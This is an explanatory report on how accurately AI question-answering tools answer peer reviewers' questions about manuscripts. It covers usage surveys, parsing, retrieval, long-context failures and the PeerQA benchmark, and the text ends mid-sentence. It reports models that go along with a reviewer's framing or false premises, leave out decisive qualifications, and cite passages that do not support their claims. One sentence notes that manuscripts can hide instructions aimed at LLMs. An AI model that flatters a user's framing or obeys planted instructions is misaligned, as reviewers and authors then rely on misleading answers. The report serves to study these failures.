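# AI question-answering tools for peer reviewers: how reliable the answers are when a reviewer queries a manuscript instead of reading it

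## What are these tools, and how many reviewers use them?

In peer review, independent experts assess research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Reviewers can now give a manuscript to a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that produces answers word by word, and ask it how many patients took part in the trial, what the symbol in the fourth equation means, or whether the statistics support the conclusion. Some use ChatGPT or another general chatbot, while others use an assistant that the publisher has built into the website where they submit their reviews. This may save reviewers time, but it also lets them judge a paper without reading it, based on answers that may be wrong.

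### How peer review works

Authors submit a manuscript to a journal or conference, where an editor (at conferences, usually an area chair) finds reviewers for it, commonly two to four. Each reviewer reads the paper, writes a report on its strengths and weaknesses, and recommends a decision. At a conference, the authors reply with a short written rebuttal; at a journal, they usually also send a revised manuscript, which may go back to the same reviewers. The editor weighs the reports against the reply and decides. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the LLM methods that researchers have built for most of these stages, from the first report to the revision.

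In 2026, the main track of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gathered 90,822 reviews of 23,918 papers, a little under four per paper, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Area chairs summarised the reviews and made recommendations, more senior chairs made the final decisions, and the conference accepted about a quarter of the papers.

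Editors assume that a reviewer has read the paper, though venues differ slightly on how much of it a reviewer must read. ICML required its 2026 reviewers to read the entire body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices or supplementary material. The publisher Frontiers, in the reviewer guidelines for its *AIRA Review Guide*, asks reviewers to read the whole manuscript, including figures and tables. Machine-learning authors often put proofs and experimental details in the appendix, so even a reviewer who follows ICML's rule may see that material only by searching it or asking an AI tool about it.

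Reviewers are under pressure to save time. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, nearly always unpaid. The number of papers also keeps growing. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 edition, about double the year before. Senior researchers feel the pressure too. Bogner and Verdecchia (2026), in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 120 reviewers, 81 of them in tenured posts, and estimated that they wrote 25 to 32 reviews each per year on average. When asked what stood in the way of better reviews, 110 of the 120 blamed their workload.

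### What it means to query a manuscript

Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, built a system in which an LLM interviews the author, turns the interview into a structured record, and answers questions from that record for reviewers, who use it "rather than reading a traditional manuscript". No major journal works this way, but the sample questions the researchers give reviewers are the ones people ask ordinary chatbots. They range from which methodology the authors used to whether the paper adequately supports its claims.

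Which methodology the authors used is a lookup question about the manuscript's contents, so anyone with the manuscript can check the answer. Whether the claims have adequate support is an evaluative question, about whether the work is sound, new or important. The text of the paper cannot settle it, since authors nearly always maintain that their claims hold. A good answer needs knowledge from outside the paper and some judgement about it.

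An answer is grounded if every claim in it is supported by an identifiable passage, table or figure in the manuscript. For example, if a reviewer asks for a trial's sample size, the tool gives a grounded answer when it replies that there were 212 participants and points to a table with that number. If the reviewer then asks how many participants dropped out, and the tool answers 9% when the manuscript doesn't report a figure, that is a hallucination, a statement by an LLM that neither the manuscript nor any real source supports. The dropout question was unanswerable, meaning that the manuscript doesn't contain enough information to answer it, and the tool should have said so. Rafi and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most critical test of trust for their question-answering component, because LLMs have a strong tendency to produce plausible answers.

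A grounded answer can still be false, however. If an abstract overstates the paper's result, a tool that reports the abstract faithfully gives a grounded answer that repeats the overstatement. Catching problems like this is a large part of a reviewer's job.

### Three ways to do it

Reviewers who want help from an LLM mostly use a general chatbot. They paste in the text or upload the PDF and type their questions. Bogner and Verdecchia asked which services reviewers used for any kind of help with a review, and 36 respondents named ChatGPT, 12 Gemini and 7 Claude. Only six ran a model on their own machines, which would keep a confidential paper off other companies' servers. ChatGPT was also well ahead in IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), a survey of physical scientists, followed by DeepSeek and Gemini. Some customised versions of ChatGPT are made specifically for peer review.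 A webinar panel in HighWire's *Understanding How Peer Reviewers Use AI Tools* listed two, one of which produces structured review feedback.

A document-chat product is software that answers questions about files the user loads into it. A well-known example is Google's NotebookLM, which was among the tools that IOP Publishing's respondents named. The HighWire panel listed Scholarcy, which summarises articles and extracts their key points and figures, and Elicit, a research assistant for literature review and question answering. Every major chatbot now accepts a PDF, so document-chat products differ from chatbots mainly in design. They steer the user towards questions about the file, while a chatbot takes questions on any topic just as readily.

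Other tools are built into the review system, where the publisher chooses the tool and the paper is already loaded. One of the most visible is Frontiers' AIRA Review Guide, an optional chat window in the reviewer's tab of the publisher's review site. It offers ready-made prompts, which Frontiers describes as "questions designed to probe the integrity and accuracy of the study", and reviewers can also type their own questions, for instance to get a summary, pull out the claims or find gaps. The guide is a later addition to AIRA, which according to the Frontiers page *Artificial intelligence* launched in 2018 as a set of automated checks. AIRA now runs more than 40 tests on a submission, for problems such as poor language and manipulated images. Frontiers developed the guide in-house and runs it as a closed system, so the manuscript is not sent to an outside chatbot. Frontiers still requires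 reviewers to read the whole manuscript themselves.

The ready-made prompts about a study's integrity and accuracy are evaluative, or close to it, so a reviewer's first contact with the tool is through the kind of question that is hardest to check against the text. Frontiers tells reviewers to validate every response, but its *AIRA Review Guide* guidelines do not distinguish the questions the tool handles well from those it handles badly.

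Hum, a company that sells manuscript-analysis software to publishers, does exactly that. Its help page for the Manuscript AI Chat addresses people doing early editorial assessment, so mainly editors, but the questions are ones that a reviewer would ask too. Hum recommends the chat for explaining a term or an equation, for finding where in the PDF the authors discuss something, for high-level summaries and for spotting contradictions within the text. It also lists six things to avoid:

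- Asking which citations are missing, because the chat may invent papers and their identifiers.
- Asking whether the work is novel, or whether the results are correct.
- Asking who should review the paper. In Hum's pilots the chat proposed people who do not exist, and sometimes the manuscript's own authors.
- Asking whether the paper suits the journal.
- Asking about fabricated data, manipulated images or paper mills (businesses that mass-produce fraudulent papers).
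- Asking for a list of the methods, where accuracy matters. The chat may take a theoretical framework or a trivial step for a method.

Most of this follows the distinction between lookup and evaluative questions, or concerns facts outside the manuscript. The last item, a list of methods, is an exception. It is one of the plainest lookup questions a reviewer could ask, but Hum still advises against relying on the answer, probably because deciding what counts as a method takes knowledge of the field. A question that looks factual may therefore still require judgement.

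Hum is less cautious in its marketing than on its help page. It built Alchemist Review with GroundedAI, a firm that evaluates citations. According to STM Publishing News' *Hum Launches Alchemist Review, an AI-Driven Peer Review Solution*, the product assesses methodologies, evaluates statistical rigour and identifies novelty, and includes a chatbot within the review environment. Both accounts could be true, since a dedicated analysis function might do better than an open chat, but a reviewer who has seen only the marketing could reasonably ask the chat whether a paper is new. Hum's list of failures also comes from pilots of a single product. It is good evidence that Hum saw these failures, but weaker evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

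Enago, a company best known for services to authors, offers a similar product called PeerAI. It gives editors a "conversational manuscript exploration" feature and reviewers an assistant that summarises the manuscript, helps to answer the questions on the review form and can help to draft the review. Enago promises less effort and more consistent reviews. Enago, Frontiers and Hum do not say in their product descriptions how often their tools give wrong answers.

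### What querying is not

Published figures on "AI in peer review" usually combine querying with other practices that carry different risks. The best known is having AI write the complete review, which the reviewer then submits as their own, perhaps after some editing. A reviewer who queries a manuscript still writes the report, or at least decides what goes into it.

An LLM can also comment on a review that a human has already finished, for instance by flagging a vague criticism. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in which 27% of the reviewers who received such feedback revised their reviews. This feedback comes after the reviewer has formed an opinion, whereas a model's answers to questions about a manuscript come before and can shape that opinion.

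A conference may also add an AI review to the human ones. For its 2026 edition, AAAI attached one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (King and Worthington, 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*). Because of the label, an editor who finds an odd statement in the AI review knows where it came from and can discount it. If a reviewer gets the same statement from a chat window and repeats it in a report, the editor receives it as an expert's finding.

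Answering questions about a manuscript overlaps with writing a review of it. A reviewer who types "what are the main weaknesses of this paper?" is asking for the core of a review.

### How common is it?

The most widely circulated figure comes from the publisher Frontiers, which surveyed 1,645 active researchers around the world in May and June 2025. In *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), Frontiers announced that 53% of reviewers now use AI tools. Its white paper, *Unlocking AI's untapped potential* (2025), shows that the survey asked how often people use AI tools when peer reviewing articles. The 53% therefore appears to include everyone who did not answer "never", even someone who once had a chatbot fix the grammar. Frontiers concedes in the white paper that regular use remains limited. It also found that 24% of reviewers had increased their use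 over the past year. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) misreports this as the share who used AI in 2024, but the survey does not support a jump from 24% to 53%.

Use varies a lot by place. It is 77% in China and 65% in Africa, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America, according to the white paper's figures as reported by NISO, a standards body for publishing and libraries. It varies less by career stage. Frontiers' *AI in peer review* (2025) reports that 61% of reviewers with up to five years' experience use AI, compared with 45% of those with fifteen years or more. The article calls this regular use, but that seems to conflict with the white paper's own remark, and the numbers more likely show the share who use AI at all. Frontiers' announcement also gives a figure of 87% for early-career researchers, which refers to AI use in their work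 generally and not to reviewing.

Reviewers most often use AI to write reports (59%), followed by summarising findings (29%) and flagging possible misconduct (28%). *AI in peer review* puts the share who use it to assess methodology, statistics or the logic of an argument at around 19%. The 59% must be a share of AI users, because only 53% of reviewers use AI at all. If the 29% and 19% have the same base, about 15% of all reviewers in the survey had used AI to summarise a paper's findings, and only about one in ten had used it to examine the substance.

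Frontiers has an interest in these results, because it runs an AI tool for reviewers and argues in the same white paper that AI's potential in peer review is largely untapped. IOP Publishing's survey is a useful comparison because the publisher barred AI from peer review at its own journals at the time. In August 2025 it invited 30,570 researchers who had recently reviewed or co-authored papers for those journals, and 348 responded. Of these, 113 (32%) had used AI to support their reviewing. The most common use was polishing a review they had already written, which 73 people had done. Forty-six had used AI to digest or summarise the article under review, and in free-text comments some described asking it to clarify unclear sections or unfamiliar topics. At most 12 had uploaded all or part of a paper and asked for a review.

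IOP Publishing's survey had a poor response rate of about 1%, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably the most likely to reply. The publisher is also not entirely neutral, since *Reviewers increasingly divided on the use of generative AI in peer review* (Holst, 2025) quotes the study's lead author in favour of building AI tools into review systems. Still, the 46 respondents who used AI to summarise papers make up 13% of the total, close to the 15% that the Frontiers figures imply. Bogner and Verdecchia, neither of whom worked for a publisher, surveyed software engineers and found that 70 of 120 did not use LLMs in reviewing at all. Eleven (9%) had a model summarise the paper, and two used one to understand its major concepts.

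In three surveys of different groups, roughly a tenth to a seventh of respondents had a model summarise the paper. The most recent survey found a higher figure for a broader use. Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML reviewers in July 2026, and half of the 1,311 respondents had used an LLM. Two thirds of those, or about a third of all respondents, had used it to understand the paper, which can include more than summarising it. The figure may also be higher partly because machine-learning researchers are early adopters and ICML had expressly allowed this use for some of its reviewers. The gap is too wide to treat as a trend, though use has probably grown since 2025.

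### The ICLR 2026 estimate

Another estimate of AI use comes from the text of reviews. In November 2025, Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on more than 70,000 published reviews from the 2026 ICLR conference. The software places each review in one of five classes, from fully human-written through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that the detector classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

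As a check, Pangram ran the same software on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was available. It mislabelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and it labelled none as fully AI-generated, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the 21%. Missed AI-written reviews are harder to rule out. A researcher's post, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, mentions reviews that were clearly written by an LLM and that the software seems to have missed.

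The detector classifies wording, which is a poor guide to how a reviewer formed an opinion. If someone studies a paper for a day, notes ten sharp objections in broken English and has a chatbot write them up, the review could well be placed in one of the AI classes. A review would pass as fully human-written if the reviewer asked a chatbot twenty questions about the paper, read none of it, and rewrote the answers in his or her own words. Emi argues that reviewers used AI for judgement as well as prose, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, whereas reviewers who only polished their own opinions should have scored like everyone else. That is suggestive, but reviewers who rely on AI may differ from the rest in other ways, and the researcher's post cites earlier analyses in which AI-written reviews scored papers more harshly.

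The surveys miss the same people for another reason. Frontiers and IOP Publishing asked whether reviewers use AI and for which tasks, so a reviewer who reads a paper twice and then asks a chatbot about one equation gives the same answer as a reviewer who reads nothing and asks about everything. To separate them, researchers would have to ask how much of the paper each reviewer had read, and those who hadn't read it might not admit it, since every reviewer knows they are supposed to.

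The remaining evidence is anecdotal and comes from reviews that an LLM probably wrote, not from reviewers querying manuscripts. One ICLR 2026 reviewer complained of too much empty space in a paper where anyone who opened the PDF would have seen figures. The most likely explanation, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, is that the model failed to process the figures and took them for blank areas of the page.

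## How does a tool answer a question about a manuscript, and where can the answer go wrong?

The ICLR reviewer's complaint about empty space probably came from a fault in the first step, when software converted the PDF into input for a model. Most tools convert the file, then either search it for passages that look relevant or give the model all of it. The model writes an answer, and some tools attach the passages that supposedly support it. Something different can go wrong at each step, and the answer usually reads just as smoothly when it does.

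### An invented manuscript

The manuscript in this example is invented, and so are the wrong answers to questions about it. It describes a randomised trial of a home walking programme for 240 adults with heart failure. Half followed the programme and half received usual care. After 12 weeks the investigators measured how far each person could walk in six minutes. The abstract claims that the programme improved walking distance in adults with heart failure, but the results table is less encouraging:

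| Group | Participants | Extra distance walked with the programme (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 240 | 6 m (−5 to 17) |
| Under 65 | 96 | 24 m (6 to 42) |
| 65 and over | 144 | −6 m (−20 to 8) |

The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Across all participants, it runs from a small loss to a modest gain, so the trial showed no clear benefit overall. Only the younger patients seem to have improved.

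The 400-page supplement contains every version of the trial protocol. An entry on page 380 shows that the primary outcome, the result the investigators had agreed to judge the programme by, was originally hospital admission within six months. They replaced it with walking distance after collecting the data. Choosing an outcome that late lets investigators pick one that came out well. The manuscript also reports that staff recorded injuries at every visit, but it gives neither the number of injuries nor the number of people who left the trial because of one.

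A reviewer uploads the paper and its supplement as a single PDF and asks four questions:

1. How much farther did people in the programme walk, across all participants?
2. Did the investigators change the primary outcome?
3. Why did the programme help older patients as much as younger ones?
4. How many participants dropped out because of an injury?

A reliable tool would answer 6 metres, with an interval that includes zero. It would point to the change on page 380, correct the assumption that older patients benefited, and say that the manuscript gives no figure for injuries.

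### Converting the PDF

A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not which numbers form a table row or which column of text comes next. Software called a parser has to work this out from the layout. *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) gives misaligned tables and merged columns as examples of parsing errors. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) found that converting scientific papers sometimes lost figure legends and captions, and that the system could not reconcile related variables in different tables.

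Parsers can lose ordinary text too. For *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) collected 579 questions from real peer reviews and had the papers' authors mark the passages that answered them. Their parser occasionally missed whole paragraphs, including some that the authors had marked. Newer software seems to do better. *SF-RAG* (2026) converted 631 papers with no observed failures, although a file can convert successfully and still have a number in the wrong column. Parsers also extract text that a human reader can't see, so a manuscript can contain hidden instructions to an LLM.

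The leading chatbots now use page images as well as extracted text. Anthropic's *PDF support* explains that Claude receives an image of each page alongside its text, and OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement for developers who send PDFs to its models. This is fairly new for many users. Under the older rules in OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, ChatGPT discarded the images in a PDF on every plan except Enterprise.

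Figures can still go missing, depending on how the reviewer supplies the paper. If a developer's tool sends OpenAI's models a Word document instead of a PDF, the models receive only the text. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* warns that embedded images may not be included when someone saves a PDF as a project file instead of attaching it to the chat. The Claude app can analyze charts and images in PDFs under 100 pages, so a reviewer who uploads the walking trial with its very long supplement might lose the figures in the main paper too.

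A page image helps only if the model reads it correctly. *MERIT* (2026) examined 405 errors that a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, made on images of tables. About two fifths were perception errors, though half of those came from questions about coloured cells. In one case the model missed a row and concluded that the table did not list the value. Larger models are better at this, but they still struggle with specialised graphics. According to *Chartography* (2026), frontier models score around 90% on an older test of scientific charts. It also introduced a harder test of 100 professional charts, including the Kaplan-Meier curves that clinical papers use to show survival over time. The best score on this test in Surge AI's *Benchmarks* is 71.6%, by Gemini 4 Argon, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.2%. Surge AI designed the test to be difficult, so the typical bar chart in a manuscript should cause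 fewer problems.

A *misread table* is an error in which the tool takes the wrong value from a table, or attaches the right value to the wrong row, column or group. Suppose the parser shifts the results of the walking trial by one row. When the reviewer asks how much farther people walked in the trial as a whole, the tool answers 24 metres, which is the value from an adjacent row. The number appears in the manuscript and fits the abstract, so the reviewer has no obvious reason to doubt it.

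### Searching for passages

Once the tool has the text, it may use retrieval, which means selecting the passages most likely to bear on the question before the model writes anything. The tool first cuts the document into passages, often of a few hundred words or fewer. A separate model then converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The tool converts the question in the same way and compares it with every passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

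similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector, p is the passage's vector, q · p is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching numbers), and ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The tool ranks the passages by score and gives the model the top few, perhaps ten. Other systems match words instead, or do both.

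The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, which is not quite the same as relevance. Suppose the reviewer asks whether the investigators changed the primary outcome. The sentence "The primary outcome was walking distance at 12 weeks" might score 0.74. The entry on page 380 reads "Version 6, section 8.1: replace 'all-cause admission' with '6MWD'", and scores 0.31. It contains neither "primary" nor "outcome", and it abbreviates the six-minute walking distance. Dozens of passages about outcomes rank above it, so the model never receives it. The tool answers that the primary outcome was walking distance and that there is no sign of a change. This is *missed evidence*, where the manuscript contains the answer but the tool fails to find or use it.

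How the tool splits the text also matters. A split can separate a table from its heading or a figure from its caption, and *RAGit* (2026) notes that such choices can substantially change the material available to the search, especially in documents that mix text, tables and figures. Baumgärtner and colleagues got better results with whole paragraphs than with single sentences, and adding the paper's title to each paragraph improved the results further in most cases. Even then, the best of their eight search methods placed on average only 69% of the relevant paragraphs in its top ten.

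Questions that draw on several parts of a document are harder still. In *PeerQA*, the evidence for 30% of the questions was scattered over the paper. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval with questions that each needed two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. The top ten passages included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. A single manuscript is much smaller, so these rates will not carry over directly. Incomplete retrieval should still worry a reviewer, because a model with half of the evidence can write a plausible answer.

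Failed searches also make tools decline questions that the manuscript answers. When Banerjee and colleagues tested questions about language technology papers, models that relied on retrieval declined 24–40% of the answerable questions, while models given the full text declined 13–18%. A reviewer who trusts such a reply may criticise authors for leaving out something that is in the paper.

### Giving the model the whole paper

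Alternatively, a tool can skip the search and put the whole manuscript into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Developers measure this in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The papers in *PeerQA* averaged just under 12,000 tokens, and current chatbots can take in many times that.

Giving the model the full text has become more effective as models have improved. In 2025, Baumgärtner and colleagues found that most of their models answered better from a few retrieved passages than from the full text. The exception was GPT-4o, the newest and strongest model they tried. In October 2026, Banerjee and colleagues reported the reverse for all five frontier models they tested on scientific papers. Each model received either the full text of eleven papers, only one of which held the answer, or the three paragraphs that ranked highest in a search. On a scale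 from 0 to 1, answers from the full text scored 0.59 to 0.70, and answers from the better of two retrieval methods scored 0.51 to 0.57. The test had only 38 answerable questions, and retrieving more than three paragraphs might have narrowed the gap. However, three open-weight models showed the same pattern on a set of 200 questions.

Some products mix the two approaches. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a system that gives the model the first 110,000 tokens of a long document and uses search for the rest, though OpenAI warns that these details may change. Under such a system, the model would receive the walking trial's entire main paper and a large part of its supplement. The change of outcome on page 380 would probably fall beyond the limit, so the model would receive it only if the search found it. A reviewer who had uploaded everything might reasonably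 assume that the model had read it all.

A model can fail to use text even when it fits in the context window. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of outputs. All three were less accurate on inputs longer than 16,000 tokens. Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. Manuscripts are often about this long. In a separate test with shorter inputs, all three models did worst when the evidence was near the middle, which is where a manuscript's methods and results usually are.

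Length can reduce accuracy well before that point. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that fact-checking accuracy tended to fall as the input grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, even though the input always contained the evidence. Part of the problem seems to be locating the evidence. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), Qwen models did much worse as the text grew to 32,000 tokens, but recovered almost completely when given only the relevant evidence.

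Accuracy depends on what the surrounding text contains as well as how long it is. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found the largest drop in accuracy when the distracting passages had the same format as the evidence. Clinical papers are full of such near-duplicates, with many similar lines of differences and confidence intervals. The paper also found that filtering the text first can help, but only if the filter keeps the evidence. A tool that filters therefore still has to select the right passages, as it does in retrieval.

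These weaknesses depend on the model and how it was trained. *LongCrafter* (2026) trained two small models on examples built around scattered evidence, and they then found the right document almost perfectly wherever it appeared in the text. Models trained on other data fell to as low as 40% accuracy when the document came late. Strong general models also do very well on easy versions of the task. In a test by Banerjee and colleagues, where the surrounding sentences looked nothing like the relevant facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash combined two facts correctly at least 98% of the time in texts of up to a million characters. For a reviewer using one of the best current models on an ordinary paper without a long supplement, the next step is probably a greater risk.

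### Writing the answer

An LLM draws on the question, the text it has received and what it learned in training when it writes an answer. Nothing keeps these sources separate, so a sentence that seems to describe the manuscript may come from the question or the training instead.

An *answer from general knowledge* draws on training data or the web when the reviewer wanted to know what the manuscript says. Some tools allow this by design. Hum's *Alchemist Review FAQ* says that the product's chat for editors runs on Gemini 3 Flash with web search and is "not limited to text within the manuscript". Outside information helps explain an unfamiliar term, but if an editor asks about injuries in the walking trial, the chat might give a typical rate for exercise programmes instead of the trial's result. The chat also receives Hum's AI-written digest of the manuscript, so a mistake in the digest could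 reappear in an answer.

A tool is most likely to answer from general knowledge instead of the manuscript when the two conflict. Banerjee and colleagues planted statements that contradicted common knowledge and told the models to rely only on the text. Most models did worse than when the planted statements were true. GLM-5.2 dropped from 79% to 72% correct, while an open-weight model from OpenAI dropped from 28% to 8%. This is a problem for peer review because a surprising result is often the reason a paper is worth publishing.

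A tool may also give an *invented answer to an unanswerable question*. If a manuscript doesn't say how many participants dropped out through injury, the tool might still answer that three did, because such papers usually report a small number. When Baumgärtner and colleagues tested whether models could recognise unanswerable questions, Mistral and Command-R answered too often, while the Llama and GPT models tended to decline questions they could have answered. Those models are now old, but developers who discourage one error still risk encouraging the other.

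A question can also assume something untrue. Someone who has read only the abstract of the walking trial might ask why the programme helped older patients as much as younger ones. A tool that explains this, perhaps by suggesting that moderate exercise suits every age, has *accepted a false premise*. This can happen even when the search finds the right table and the parser reads it perfectly, if the tool doesn't check whether the programme helped both groups equally before explaining why.

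Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether models challenge false claims contained in a request. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and turned each into five requests, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting citations. The reasoning models they tested, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. Reasoning helped only a little. The models dated from 2025 and had no document to check the claims against, so a current model given the manuscript may do better. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, found that models that take in pictures as well as text also struggle to recognise false premises.

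Telling a model to question everything can make its answers worse. According to the full title of *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), weak checking of premises degrades performance on general questions. If a tool wrongly corrects a well-informed reviewer, the reviewer may learn to ignore its corrections.

*Agreement with the reviewer's framing* is subtler, because the question may contain no factual mistake. A reviewer could ask "Why is this trial unconvincing?" or "What makes this trial convincing?" and get a competent case for either view, built from true facts about the same paper. The wording of the request matters a great deal. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that, at the most insistent of five levels of wording, even reasoning models failed to challenge 37–70% of false claims. They suggest that a model may treat agreement as what the user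 wants. A reviewer's first impression of the paper will shape the questions, and the answers may then seem to confirm it.

The answer may also be true and still mislead. "Patients under 65 walked 24 metres farther" accurately reports the walking trial's table but leaves out that participants as a whole showed no clear benefit. This is a *true answer that omits a decisive qualification*, one that would change the reader's conclusion. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two models had supported false claims, and found selective use of facts, omission of contrary evidence or misrepresentation in the models' reasoning in 43% of them.

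Omission seems to be the larger problem in the newest models. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which tests models on long and fragmented medical records, the most accurate model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 98.9% for accuracy. The best score for completeness, by a different model, was 64.8%. No model gave answers that were both complete and free of contradictions more than 43.9% of the time. GPT-6.2 Sol almost never contradicted the record, so it must have left out something important in more than half of its answers. These records are messier than a manuscript and the test questions are hard, so the omission rate for a typical paper is probably lower. Omissions are still a concern because reviewers can spot a false statement more easily than a missing one.

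### Attaching the evidence

Some tools show the passage of the manuscript that is meant to support each answer. A tool based on retrieval can display the passages it found, while a model given the whole paper can cite the lines or pages it used. Asking for evidence may also improve the answer. Banerjee and colleagues found that, on very long texts, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models rose by 9 to 19 percentage points when they also had to cite their sources, though other models gained less or nothing.

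The models varied in how completely they cited the evidence. In a test where the answer depended on two separate sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 65% of the time but the second only 21%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited both at least 95% of the time. So the better models can cite evidence well, at least when the task is clear and has two known pieces of evidence.

A *real citation that does not support the claim* points to a genuine passage, often on the right topic, that does not establish what the tool has asserted. Suppose the tool replies that three participants in the walking trial dropped out because of an injury, and cites the sentence "Staff recorded injuries at every visit". The model made up the number, and the citation makes it look supported. A reviewer who opens the passage will see the problem at once, but one who only notices the citation may become more confident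 in the answer.

Answers are easier to check if the tool has to quote the manuscript, because the reviewer can search the PDF for the quotation. OpenAI suggests instructions that tell ChatGPT to give the section number and exact text behind each answer, and to reply "No information found" when there is none. In its *AIRA Review Guide* guidelines, Frontiers makes reviewers responsible for supporting their own analysis with links or references to the text.

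Checking the quoted passage works well for catching invented numbers, and for catching misread tables if the reviewer looks at the original page. It is much less useful for catching missed evidence. For example, a tool that wrongly answers that nobody changed the primary outcome can quote, exactly and from the right part of the paper, the sentence that names walking distance as the primary outcome. The evidence of the change is on page 380 of the supplement, and the answer gives the reviewer no reason to look there.

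## How often are the answers correct and supported by the paper?

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *PeerQA* is the closest to peer review, since its questions come from real reviews and its answers from the papers' authors. The models originally tested on it date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are outdated. The questions are still useful, and researchers have since tested a 2026 model on them.

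### Real reviewers' questions

To build the test, Baumgärtner and colleagues collected every sentence that ended in a question mark, nearly 18,000, from a large set of public reviews. Because reviewers' questions often make sense only alongside the sentences before them, the researchers had a language model rewrite each one to stand alone. They removed rhetorical questions and questions about typos, then emailed authors to ask them to answer questions about their own papers. The final set has 579 questions on 208 papers. About nine tenths concerned machine learning or language technology, and the rest came from fields such as geoscience and public health. The authors highlighted evidence in the published PDF, wrote a short answer, or did both. They marked 112 questions as unanswerable.

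Many of these are lookup questions, though not trivial ones. In a sample of 100, 44 were requests to clarify the methods or the data, and 12 were requests to justify a decision. One reviewer asked how the authors had kept training examples out of the test set. Another asked whether the orientation of a map grid affected how much sunlight reached the glaciers in a simulation.

The first task is retrieval, in which a search method has to find the paragraphs that the authors highlighted. The main measure is recall at 10:

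recall at 10 = relevant paragraphs in the top ten ÷ all relevant paragraphs

If the authors highlighted text in four paragraphs and the search ranks three of them in its top ten, the score is 0.75. The best method averaged 0.69, and simple word matching averaged 0.64. Questions with evidence in separate parts of the paper were not consistently harder, perhaps because those parts sometimes repeated the same information.

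In the answerability task, a model receives a question with some or all of the paper and must either answer or reply that there is no answer. The researchers scored answerable and unanswerable questions separately because a model that always answers would do perfectly on the first group while failing every question in the second. Every model tended to answer either too often or too rarely.

The quality of the answers was harder to judge. The researchers used several automatic measures to compare each answer with the authors' own. One of them, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Another uses a model trained to detect whether one text supports the other, and in a third, an LLM grades the answer from 1 to 5. When the researchers graded 100 answers by hand, the support-detection model's scores correlated only moderately with their grades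 (0.45).

*PeerQA* also examines the 80 answers by GPT-3.5 that scored lowest. The model had received exactly the passages that the manuscript's authors highlighted, so a bad search could not explain the low scores. Thirty-five of the answers were correct but had scored badly on at least one measure because they were wordier than the authors' answer or phrased differently. Ten more were partly correct. Eight contained reasoning errors, some of which led to the opposite of the right conclusion, and six failed because the evidence was only implicit or took expert knowledge to interpret. In most of the remaining cases the test was at fault, sometimes because the highlighted passage made no sense without another part of the paper, and sometimes because the authors had answered from their own knowledge. A low score on *PeerQA* is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

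### A 2026 model on the same questions

*ScholarStack* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Max, a recent Alibaba model, on *PeerQA*. The team also works at Alibaba, but it was promoting a system for organising research papers and used the plain model as a baseline. The model received the whole paper in one setup and only the passages that a search found in the other.

On answerability, the model was right 72% of the time with the whole paper and 65% with retrieved passages. Those figures sound respectable until one notices that 383 of the 495 questions in this part of the test were answerable. A tool that never declined a question would have scored 77%. The F1 scores are more informative. F1 combines precision (of the questions the model declined, the share it was right to decline) with recall (of the questions it should have declined, the share it did decline):

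F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*ScholarStack* reports the accuracy and the F1 scores but not the underlying counts, which can be worked out from them:

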